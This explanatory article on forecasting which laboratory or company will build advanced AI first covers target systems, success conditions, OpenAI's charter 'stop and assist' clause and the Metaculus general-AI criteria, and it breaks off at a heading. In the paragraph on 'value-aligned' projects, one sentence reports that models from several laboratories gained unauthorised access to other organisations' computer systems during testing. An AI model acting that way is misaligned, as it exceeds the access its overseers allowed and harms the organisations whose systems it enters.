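# Comparing which AI institution is likeliest to build advanced AI, and the criteria the comparison needs

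## What the question asks and who needs an answer

Forecasting which institution will build advanced AI means comparing companies, state projects and research groups by how likely each is to reach some future level of machine capability first. "Advanced AI" is a loose term for systems well beyond today's, and the companies also use it loosely. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining "advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit, and then sets out the company's own definition of success. The term may be precise enough for a statement of purpose, but a forecaster needs to know which system the question is about and how anyone would recognise it.

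### The basic terms

Most of the candidates are frontier laboratories, the organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok.

The milestone people name most often is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary considerably. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very sloppy term" in an interview covered in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, and said that some people would apply it to any one of the five levels OpenAI uses to track its progress.

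Computing power, or compute, is the amount of calculation that chips perform to train and run a model. How much capability a laboratory gets from its compute depends on its methods. A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which three times the compute, combined with methods three times as efficient, produces a ninefold "effective scaleup". A laboratory with a third of its rival's chips could in principle match it with methods three times as efficient, so counting chips is not enough to determine who is ahead.

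A probability forecast attaches a number to an event, such as a 30% chance that a given laboratory builds AGI by the end of 2028. One outcome cannot show that the number was wrong, but a long run of forecasts can. If events that a forecaster rates at 30% happen far more or less often than that, the forecaster's numbers are unreliable. A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the chance of A given that B is true. Suppose there is a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI by the end of 2028, and a 50% chance that laboratory X is first if somebody does so by then. The chance that X is first and meets that deadline is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Many disagreements about who is "likely to win" arise because one person quotes the conditional probability (here 50%) and another quotes the overall probability (here 30%).

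Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a forecasting question, including who judges and by what date. Without them, two people can agree on every fact about a new system and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

### Who uses the comparison

AI laboratories use the comparison in their own decisions. Anthropic's earlier safety policy included a pledge to stop training a model past a danger threshold unless the company could be certain the model was safe. Anthropic dropped the pledge in 2026, and Semafor quoted one executive as explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It has therefore adopted what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, which apply where it can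 be confident that other relevant developers are taking the same precautions. To apply them, Anthropic's leadership must judge which developers are relevant, which depends on how close each one is to building advanced AI.

Governments have to decide which AI developers to buy from and which to monitor. Murgia's Financial Times article *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* recounts how the Trump administration publicly cut ties with Anthropic in February 2026, after the company opposed the use of AI for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and Google followed. A defence ministry that excludes a supplier is assuming, knowingly or not, that it can do without whatever that supplier builds next. A regulator with few inspectors must likewise choose which developers to inspect.

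For funders, the comparison matters mostly for deciding when to spend. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, holds a stake worth roughly $200 billion and announced in March that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and policy advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, finds that pace surprising because Altman has said he expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, money the foundation holds back for later years will arrive after the period it was meant to influence, but waiting looks much better if AGI comes a decade later than he expects.

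Someone choosing a job may want to work at the laboratory that will build the most consequential systems first, or may want to avoid adding to the lead of a laboratory they distrust. Either way, the choice depends on both a laboratory's chance of being first and how much one more employee could change there. A small laboratory with a modest chance can be a better choice than a large one with a good chance if one employee could change more at the small one.

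Investors care about returns, so which institution builds advanced AI first matters to them only so far as it brings in money, and it may not. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier, even though the company had released its GPT-6.2 models on November 17, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Gupta in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. Two weeks is too short a time to judge a product, and a billing error complicated the launch. Still, the figures give anyone buying shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, which have both filed to go public, a reason not to assume that a better model will quickly raise sales.

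So these people are using the same words to ask different questions. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, an October 2026 article on who will "win" in 2027, makes a similar point. It says that no laboratory has defined winning in a filing, and that a benchmark lead, a cheap model that businesses run and a large distribution network are separate things.

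### A decision that depends on the answer: OpenAI's charter clause

In one case a laboratory has tied its own future to the comparison in writing. The charter that OpenAI published in 2018 contains a passage about rivals. The company was worried that late-stage AGI development would turn into a race without time for safety precautions. It therefore committed itself to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The specifics would be worked out in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." (This clause is separate from the AGI provision that OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft, which concerned commercial rights.)

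The promise follows from the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". For an organisation that means this, helping a trustworthy rival build AGI counts as success.

It is hard to apply. The charter explains "close" only by giving a typical trigger, and the words "typical" and "might" leave OpenAI free to pick another. "Success" could mean that the rival builds AGI at all, that it does so before OpenAI, or that it does so safely, and these have different probabilities. OpenAI's definition of AGI does not help much either, since it includes no list of "economically valuable work" and no measure of "most".

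"Value-aligned" is even harder to judge. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, having presented itself since its founding as a custodian of safe AI. An OpenAI director inclined to honour the clause could point to that record. A reluctant director could answer that Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, and that its models, like OpenAI's and Meta's, have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during testing. Both would have their facts right. The charter names nobody to decide between them, so in practice the decision falls to OpenAI, which has the most to lose from finding that a rival qualifies.

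The clause nonetheless survived a change in the company's legal form. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for allowing the change. Paragraph 4 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the charter, described there as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives a matching condition, that the company use those principles to carry out its mission. Based on this settlement, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast summary from a careers-advice organisation, describes the "stop and assist" commitment as still binding. That is a fair description of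 the charter's standing, but it is little help in applying the commitment. The California agreement sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court, but it doesn't define a qualifying project or give a judge a method for estimating its chances.

The charter, including the clause promising to stop competing, was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and Not For Private Gain found it there again in September. But OpenAI has since published a newer statement of its principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated April 26, lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not repeat the promise to stop competing. The closest it comes is saying that OpenAI expects it will sometimes have to work with governments, international bodies and "other AGI efforts" until serious safety problems are solved. In its public policy agenda of June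 3, OpenAI (2026) said these five principles guide its work.

Later statements suggest the same. In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, though the firms still compete, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, proposes shared safety limits within an ecosystem "in which many companies can succeed" and does not mention standing aside for one of them. Altman promised in April to be open about when and why OpenAI's operating principles change, and the company has not announced that it has repealed the clause. It has also given little sign of how it regards the commitment, which is why Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm the promise and describe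 its preparations for carrying it out. Most likely, the clause remains formally in force and nobody at OpenAI is making plans based on it.

### Had the trigger been met?

In March 2026 a blogger argued that OpenAI had already met its own charter's condition for stopping and ought to stop. *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, a summary on the developer site daily.dev, gives two reasons. Altman's predictions for AGI had shortened to roughly two years, and OpenAI's flagship models trailed those of Anthropic and Google on a public ranking of chatbots. On this argument, a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within about that time.

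The first ground is weaker than it seems, because Altman's dates mostly concern OpenAI's own systems, and not all of them are about AGI. The 2028 date in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* is OpenAI's goal for building a fully autonomous AI researcher. Fortune (2025) reported Altman saying he would be "very surprised" if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models" that do things people cannot. Neither is an estimate of a rival's chances. If anything, a chief executive who expects his own company to build advanced AI soon gives a reason to think that the rival will not be first.

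The second ground is not enough to support the conclusion, even if the ranking is perfectly accurate. These rankings order released models by test scores or by users' votes between pairs of answers. First place means that a model did better than the others on that measure on that day. It does not show how far the model is from AGI, and every model on the list could be two years away or twenty. The rankings also leave out models that a laboratory has trained and uses internally but has not released, and these may matter most for this question.

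A ranking doesn't give the probability that anybody builds AGI within a set period, or each project's chance of being first if somebody does. Both are needed to tell whether a project meets the typical trigger of a 50% chance within two years. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and that if somebody does, Anthropic and Google each have a 40% chance of being first and OpenAI has 20%. Anthropic and Google would then each have a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) of being first within the two years. There would be a 56% chance that one of them beats OpenAI in that time, but neither would meet the trigger on its own. To pass 50%, a single project would need a conditional chance above about 71% (0.5 divided by 0.7).

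The condition might still have been met in March 2026, on some definition of AGI and some estimate of Anthropic's prospects, but the post's two grounds could not establish that it was.

A forecaster who wanted to test the clause properly would have to make several decisions in order, because each depends on the one before. The forecaster would first specify the kind of system and its intended use, then the observable condition that counts as success and the person or body that judges it. The next step would be to list the candidates, including a place for institutions that nobody has thought of or founded yet, and state what the forecast assumes about pauses, laws and secrecy. The forecaster could then decide which evidence matters, since the importance of a lead in chips, for example, may depend heavily on the target. After weighing the evidence, the forecaster would assign probabilities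 and check them against other people's existing forecasts.

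## Choosing the kind of system and its intended use

Anyone comparing institutions first has to choose a target system, which is a specific kind of AI system with a specific intended use. Different systems take different assets to build. A company with many chips may own no robots and have no way to run a drug trial, so the institution most likely to build one kind of advanced AI may be unlikely to build another.

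Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary enormously with the choice of target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of such forecasts for RAND, a US policy research organisation, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. The choice of target also changes which institutions are serious candidates to get there first.

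### What each target takes to build

A system that automates AI research, such as the fully autonomous AI researcher OpenAI aims to build by 2028, would do most of its work inside the laboratory that built it. To build one, a laboratory needs strong internal models, chips for running experiments, a large stock of its own code and past results, and researchers who can tell good work from bad. It doesn't need customers or a public release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the obvious candidates, and the largest Chinese developers are candidates too. Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, but they think only the laboratories can track it well. The candidates are hard to rank because outsiders have to infer this automation from indirect signals, and a laboratory that fears its competitors or regulators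 has reason to keep its figures private.

A general assistant sold to the public has to be cheap to run, reliable for untrained users, and safe enough to release, and its developer needs a way to reach users. Google can put an assistant into its search engine and phones, Meta can put one into WhatsApp and Instagram, and OpenAI already has ChatGPT's users. Meta is therefore a stronger candidate here than for automating research. A laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use might be the first to automate research without competing to build a public assistant.

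Much smaller organisations become candidates when the target is a system for one science. In mathematics, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians are leaving universities to join four startups (Harmonic, Logical Intelligence, Axiom Math and Math Inc) as well as OpenAI and Google. On October 26, 2026, Axiom released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The new proof was about 43.1 million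 lines long, and the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record to complete it.

Axiom did this without the resources of a frontier laboratory. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people. The company raised $200 million in March 2026, about a thousandth of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, it also trained its own models to be good at mathematics, and one of its Lean experts taught the agents what well-made work looks like. For this task, specialist staff and training seem to have made up for a much smaller budget.

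But checking a known proof and finding a new one are different uses, and the candidates may rank differently for each. The large laboratories look stronger at finding new proofs. By Mehta's account, OpenAI released 719 manuscripts on some of the hardest problems in mathematics in a single month. One of its unreleased models also proved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, where the goal is a rigorous foundation for the equations behind much of particle physics. "An AI mathematician" could describe a system for either use, so a forecaster who writes only that has not specified which ranking is wanted.

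Drug discovery depends far more on assets outside the computer. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, is testing a drug called rentosertib against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in July that AI had identified the protein the drug acts on and helped produce the molecule. In an earlier trial, patients on the highest reported daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large late-stage test before approval, received the drug in September, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). That trial compares the drug with a placebo over 52 weeks. Its lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if things go well.

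A rival with a much better model would still have to wait those 52 weeks. It would also need chemists, hospitals willing to enrol patients, and probably pharmaceutical partners, which Insilico already has in Eli Lilly, Takeda and others. These give the company a lead that has little to do with model size. But one drug is weak evidence about a drug-finding system. Rentosertib could fail even if the system is good on average, or succeed even if most of the system's other suggestions are useless.

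Lists of contenders for AGI seldom include Axiom or Insilico, and neither company's achievement is a good reason to add it. The achievements show that such lists are the wrong ones to use for finding the leader in mathematics or medicine.

Robot controllers need data about the physical world, which is scarce. Language models learned from text on the internet, but nobody has a comparable record of physical actions such as gripping a cup. Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University quoted in the Associated Press article *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026), notes that picking up a mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*, a newsletter, describes collecting enough real-world data as a mixture of impossible and expensive. Many developers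 have therefore turned to world models, AI systems that predict how a physical scene will change, partly so that robots can practise in simulation.

The term "world model" covers very different kinds of system. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the startup World Labs, divides them into renderers, which produce convincing images; simulators, which represent physical structure faithfully; and planners, which choose a robot's next action. Renderers sell best today, but robots can't reliably learn much from them. A company could therefore lead in world models, as the public understands them, and still be far from controlling a robot.

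Companies with robots already in use have a further advantage, since they can learn from what goes wrong. Sacra's investor research report *AMI Labs commercialization risk from deploy-focused rivals* argues that private data on failures in the field matters more than laboratory benchmarks once buyers ask about unusual cases. It also notes that companies such as Figure, which makes humanoid robots, can adjust the model, sensors and hardware together. Skild AI, which supplies control software for many kinds of robot, improves its model with data from its customers' machines, according to Sacra's *Product-first World Labs vs Research-first AMI*. Waymo and Tesla have fleets of cars. Google DeepMind works on world models as well as language models, so it should rank higher against Anthropic here than it does for research automation.

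Chip makers and universities are also involved. AMD, which competes with Nvidia in AI chips, has agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, according to InfoCity's *AMD приобретает разработчика искусственного интеллекта World Labs за $8,2 млрд* (2026). In November a university in Abu Dhabi released a world model called PAN 2, including its weights and training code, for anyone to use and modify, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). If good world models become free, robots and field data will matter more, which would favour companies like Figure over companies that sell only a model.

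For a military or intelligence system, a developer's relations with the government can matter more than its technical strength. The developer needs a contract, staff with security clearances, and access to secret data or to weapons for testing. The Trump administration's break with Anthropic made the company less likely to build such a system, and OpenAI and Google more likely to, although the quality of Anthropic's models had not changed. Defence contractors and the agencies themselves are also candidates. The specific use matters too, because software that guides a drone has to run on a small chip with no connection to a data centre, while software that reads intercepted messages can use as many chips as the agency will pay for.

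A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Building one requires microscopes that resolve single connections between neurons, software that traces each neuron through millions of images, and measurements of how living neurons respond. In 2024 a consortium led from Princeton University published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The serious candidates to build an emulation are mostly neuroscience institutes, such as the Allen Institute in Seattle and the Janelia campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Google is also a candidate, because of its brain-mapping group much more than the quality of Gemini.

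### Ambiguity about the target and uncertainty about the route

Averaging a laboratory's estimated chances across several possible targets can mislead a forecaster. The following example illustrates the problem with invented numbers for three laboratories and two targets.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to automate AI research | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| First to build a general robot controller | 20% | 20% | 60% |
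| Even blend of the two | 35% | 25% | 40% |

The blend makes C the favourite at 40% by combining its 20% chance of being first to automate research with its 60% chance of being first with the robot controller. A regulator that cared about automated research and relied on the blend would send its inspectors to C, even though A is much more likely to automate research first.

The result also depends on the weights, and A overtakes C if research automation gets more than about 57% of the weight. Learning more about the laboratories can't settle what the weight should be, because it describes what the person asking had in mind. The remedy is to ask that person or to publish both forecasts. Averaging does make sense for someone betting on a badly worded question that a judge will later interpret, because the judge's choice of meaning is a future event to which the bettor can reasonably assign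 a probability.

Uncertainty about the technical route is another matter. Here the target is fixed, but nobody knows which method will reach it first. Sarma and colleagues found a good deal of disagreement of this sort: people with similar training, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they share a definition. More careful wording will not remove it. The forecaster should average over the routes, weighting each by its probability:

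P(lab is first) = sum over routes of P(route) × P(lab is first | route)

P(route) is the probability that the first successful system comes by that route. The routes must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the first success comes from extending and improving today's language models, and a 20% chance that it comes from another method. An established laboratory has a 40% chance of being first on the language-model route and a 5% chance on the other. A newcomer has a 2% chance on the language-model route and a 50% chance on the other.

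- Established laboratory: 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33, or 33%.
- Newcomer: 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.116, or 11.6%.

Each figure is the probability of a single event. The newcomer's chance depends almost entirely on the unfamiliar route. If the probability of that route falls from 20% to 10%, the newcomer's chance drops from 11.6% to 6.8%, while the established laboratory's rises only from 33% to 36.5%. The newcomer is more likely than the laboratory if the probability of the unfamiliar route is above about 46%.

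### AMI Labs and the bet on world models

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) is a real newcomer of this type. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years running AI research at Meta, left in November 2025 and founded AMI in Paris the following month. It has since raised about $1 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, are useful but will not lead to real intelligence.

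AMI Labs is building world models instead. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and AMI argues on its website that this kind of training works poorly on data from cameras and other sensors because much of that data is unpredictable. AMI's models are meant to learn an abstract representation that omits unpredictable details. For example, a driver needs to foresee that the car in front will brake, but can ignore how the leaves beside the road will move.

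How much this argument helps AMI depends on the target. At a talk in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun granted that predicting the next word works very well in programming and mathematics, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). His evidence for its limits came from the physical world, where no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere, though a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. Automating AI research is largely programming and mathematics, so by LeCun's account language models are well suited to much of it. A forecaster who agrees with him should still give AMI a low chance of automating AI research first, but could rate its chances much higher for robot control.

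On November 18, 2026 LeCun, Randall Balestriero and Kerda Varaku published new evidence about the route itself, in work on world models that reason about what would have happened otherwise. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a boat that an unknown current has pushed off course. The question is where the boat would have ended up if it had steered differently in the same current. The researchers prove that a world model trained only on what actually happened can't answer such questions on its own, however much data it has. Their solution combines the observed outcome, which carries information about the current, with the model's predictions for other actions. In four physics simulators, this raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, with no retraining.

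This large improvement makes the world-model route somewhat more credible. It is weaker evidence about whether that route will beat language models, because the limitation the researchers proved and then worked around is one of world models themselves, and a simulator is much tidier than a kitchen or a street.

Even if world models succeed, AMI might not. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* reports that Michael Rabbat, one of AMI's co-founders, said the company is still researching and building and has no product plans or timetable to share. World Labs already has a product, Marble, which generates scenes that users can explore. The two companies also differ in method. World Labs uses generative models to build three-dimensional scenes out of millions of tiny particles, according to VentureBeat. Google DeepMind and the Abu Dhabi university are working on world models as well, so the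 50% that the invented newcomer had on its favoured route looks too high for AMI.

The split into two routes may also be too simple, because the first successful system might combine them. Infobae notes that language models and world models could be complementary. Suppose the forecaster now gives 60% to language models alone, 30% to a combination and 10% to world models alone. If the established laboratory has a 35% chance of being first with a combined system and the newcomer 8%, their overall chances become 35% and 8.6%. Even if LeCun is right that language models are not enough, the established laboratory could still be first by adding a world model to its existing language model.

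### Does a general system make the use irrelevant?

Sorting systems by use may seem pointless if people are waiting for a general system. Such a system could do research, talk to customers, prove theorems and control robots, so whoever builds it would rank first for every use.

Mathematics gives this objection real support. In 2026 Anthropic had dozens of agents running its general-purpose model Claude produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They took 11 days over a job that mathematicians had expected to last years, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. This is the same kind of work that Axiom does with specially trained models. Some developers of specialist mathematics systems already run them on general models from the frontier laboratories, partly to avoid retraining whenever the library of checked mathematics changes. (Who deserves the credit in such cases is a separate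 problem.)

Work on specialist systems could also lead to general ones. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon, told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested in the subject because they see the combination of machine learning and mathematical precision as the key to general intelligence. If they are right, a forecaster would have to include Axiom on the list of possible AGI developers after all.

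A system with general abilities can still be unfit for a particular use, sometimes because of its cost. A system that costs $1,000 an hour to run would be a bargain for a laboratory if it did the work of a whole research team, but it would be too expensive as an assistant for the public. The same model could be ready for research use years before anyone made it cheap enough for public use.

Required reliability varies just as much. In mathematics, a model can fail nine times out of ten and still be valuable, because the proof checker Lean rejects every faulty proof. People can even rely on results they don't fully understand. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five physicists who assessed OpenAI's Yang–Mills result confirmed that the Lean code matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof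 in ordinary language. A household robot has no comparable safeguard. If it picks up a thousand objects a day and succeeds 99.9% of the time, it will still drop about one a day, and checking its work afterwards can't undo the damage.

Lack of access can rule out a use entirely, however capable the system is. The model behind the Yang–Mills result was unreleased, so no hospital or robot maker could build on it. Anthropic's break with the Trump administration had a similar effect on the Pentagon's access to its models.

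A laboratory that has trained mainly on text and code will also have to find robot data, which is scarce. Eric Xing, president of the university that released PAN 2, compares learning about the world from text with trying to learn to swim from theory alone. Xing has a world model to promote, and the investor Steve Jang, who told the Associated Press that he doesn't expect "one large, dense model to rule them all", has put money into several companies that would benefit if he is right. The shortage of robot data exists regardless of these interests.

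A sufficiently capable general system might overcome most of these obstacles by designing its own experiments and reducing its own running costs. A forecaster can allow for this by including "a general system gets there first" as one of the routes in the sum and weighting it according to the target. In mathematics, this route should probably get more than half the weight, since general models already do much of the specialists' work. It should get less for household robots. It should get very little for an approved drug within the next four years, because the developers most likely to have one already have drugs in late-stage trials.

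## Deciding what counts as success and who judges it

Choosing a target system narrows a forecast, but two laboratories can build such systems in the same year and each have a reasonable case for having been first. A forecaster therefore also needs a success condition, which is what must be observed for an institution to count as having built the target system, and someone to judge whether an institution has met that condition.

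### The choices in a success condition

The breadth of tasks and the level of performance have to be considered together. Suppose a laboratory's model outperforms the best human programmers but can't remember what a user told it last week. The laboratory may be well ahead if the success condition averages over many tasks, but it hasn't met the condition if every task is required. The comparison group matters too, since a typical adult, a typical professional and the world's best professional set very different standards.

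A limit on cost can change which laboratory wins. Without one, a laboratory could spend $1 million on computing for a job that a person would do for $500, and still be first. A slower rival with cheaper methods might win if costs were capped.

Reliability matters most for long tasks. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without error only about 36% of the time (0.95^20), assuming errors are independent and not corrected. At 99% per step, the figure rises to about 82%. The condition should also specify how much human help the system may have. A model that writes a good report after an expert has broken the job into 30 instructions is much less autonomous than one that needs a single request.

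The comparison also has to specify whether an unreleased system counts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it; people use it in products and workflows; and it begins to affect productivity, jobs or security on a large scale. The gaps between these stages vary greatly. American manufacturing took two to four decades to gain productivity from electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. If success requires public release, the comparison partly measures how willing a laboratory is to release its models.

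Whether success requires safety can change which laboratory ranks first. OpenAI's charter refers to building "safe and beneficial AGI", but its definition of AGI does not require safety. If success requires only capability, a laboratory can improve its chances of being first by skipping tests that a more careful rival is still running. If the system must also be safe, skipping those tests may make the laboratory lose. Forecasters should estimate separately each laboratory's chance of being first to build a capable system and its chance of being first to build one that is also safe.

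Safety is also harder to establish. If a system completes 1,000 independent supervised tasks without a serious incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. This is the 95% upper limit, which is approximately three divided by the number of tasks. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 3,000 serious incidents. The estimate also assumes that the system behaves the same way without supervision.

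### What the main definitions require

OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", covers autonomy, performance level and breadth, but it sets no cost limit or reliability standard and names no judge. Its breadth may also shift over time, because work that machines take over tends to become cheap. The remaining human jobs then make up a larger share of economic value, so the "most" threshold gets harder to reach. A forecaster who uses this definition should fix the list of jobs and their value as of a particular year.

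In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels instead of a single threshold. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces their scheme, which rates a system's performance separately from its generality. Level 0 is no AI. An "emerging" system (level 1) is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems (levels 2 to 4) reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system (level 5) outperforms everyone. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo count as narrow virtuoso systems. The scheme also includes a separate scale for autonomy.

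Under this scheme, a forecast of who will be "first to AGI" has to name a level, because one laboratory could be first to competent AGI and another first to expert AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up, argues that the field still lacks empirical grounding and proposes a list of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." It scores systems on ten areas of ability, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% signifies AGI. The areas come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that draws on a century of intelligence testing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

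GPT-5 earned the full 10% in mathematics and in reading and writing, but 0% in long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. With full marks in the other nine areas, it would have scored 90% and still not been AGI. The first institution to reach 100% may therefore be the one that fixes the hardest weakness, even if a rival has had a higher total for years. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that the systems in the 2025 study fail because the standard requires parity across the whole profile. The models now on sale are several generations newer, so neither the 57% score nor this conclusion applies to them.

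Hendrycks and colleagues are clear that they measure human-level cognition, not the economy's combined skills, and that they leave out physical ability. They are less clear about who judges whether a system meets their definition. Anyone can assess the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date, but two assessors can reach different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that the definition doesn't specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

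### The Metaculus question on general AI

By July 2026 about 1,900 people had forecast when someone would devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, gives the criteria in full. A single system must be able to do all of the following:

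- Pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges exchange text, images and audio with it, ask difficult questions and try to expose it as a machine.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people, given suitable robot hardware.
- Answer questions in many fields, with at least 75% accuracy in every one and 90% on average.
- Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

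The system must also be "unified", so a developer can't just join four specialist programs. For example, the system should be able to explain its answers or report its progress while it builds the car.

The car requirement strongly affects which company is predicted to win. Anthropic could lead on the Turing test, the questions and the programming, and still lose to a company with better robot control, such as Google DeepMind. The definition from Hendrycks and colleagues excludes motor skills, so under it Anthropic's weaker robot control would not count against it.

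The question oddly requires a system to pass the Turing test "reliably" but accepts a single well-designed demonstration, and one demonstration is also enough for the car task. A developer whose robot succeeds in one attempt out of five has about an 89% chance of filming at least one success in ten independent attempts. The wording has also varied. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a saved copy of the Metaculus page from February 2026, requires only the 90% average on the knowledge test. A system that scored 60% in one field and 95% in the rest could pass under that wording and fail under Manifold's.

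The question can resolve in three ways, and whichever happens first decides it. Someone can directly demonstrate a system that meets every criterion; its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system can meet them; or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses can decide by majority vote. The official date is when someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities. The invented sequence of events below shows how much the route matters.

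| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Lab C publishes a paper describing a new system. Nobody notices that the system meets the criteria. |
| March | Lab B states that its unreleased system can pass every test, but shows nothing. |
| May | The committee studies Lab C's paper and votes that its system qualifies. |
| June | Lab A passes all four tests in front of an audience. |

Lab A wins if only demonstrations count, Lab B wins if developers' statements decide the question, and Lab C wins if a committee does. Under the actual rule, Lab B wins in March if its statement is credible. Otherwise, Lab C wins by the committee's vote in May, and the official date moves back to January. Lab A loses in both cases, although it is the only lab to have shown anyone its system at work. The outcome depends on whether Lab B's statement is credible, and the criteria don't name anyone to judge that.

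This hardly matters for Metaculus's question, which is about a date, because the two possible dates are only weeks apart. But it would matter a lot to anyone who used these criteria to ask which company would be first.

### How far a definition can move a forecast

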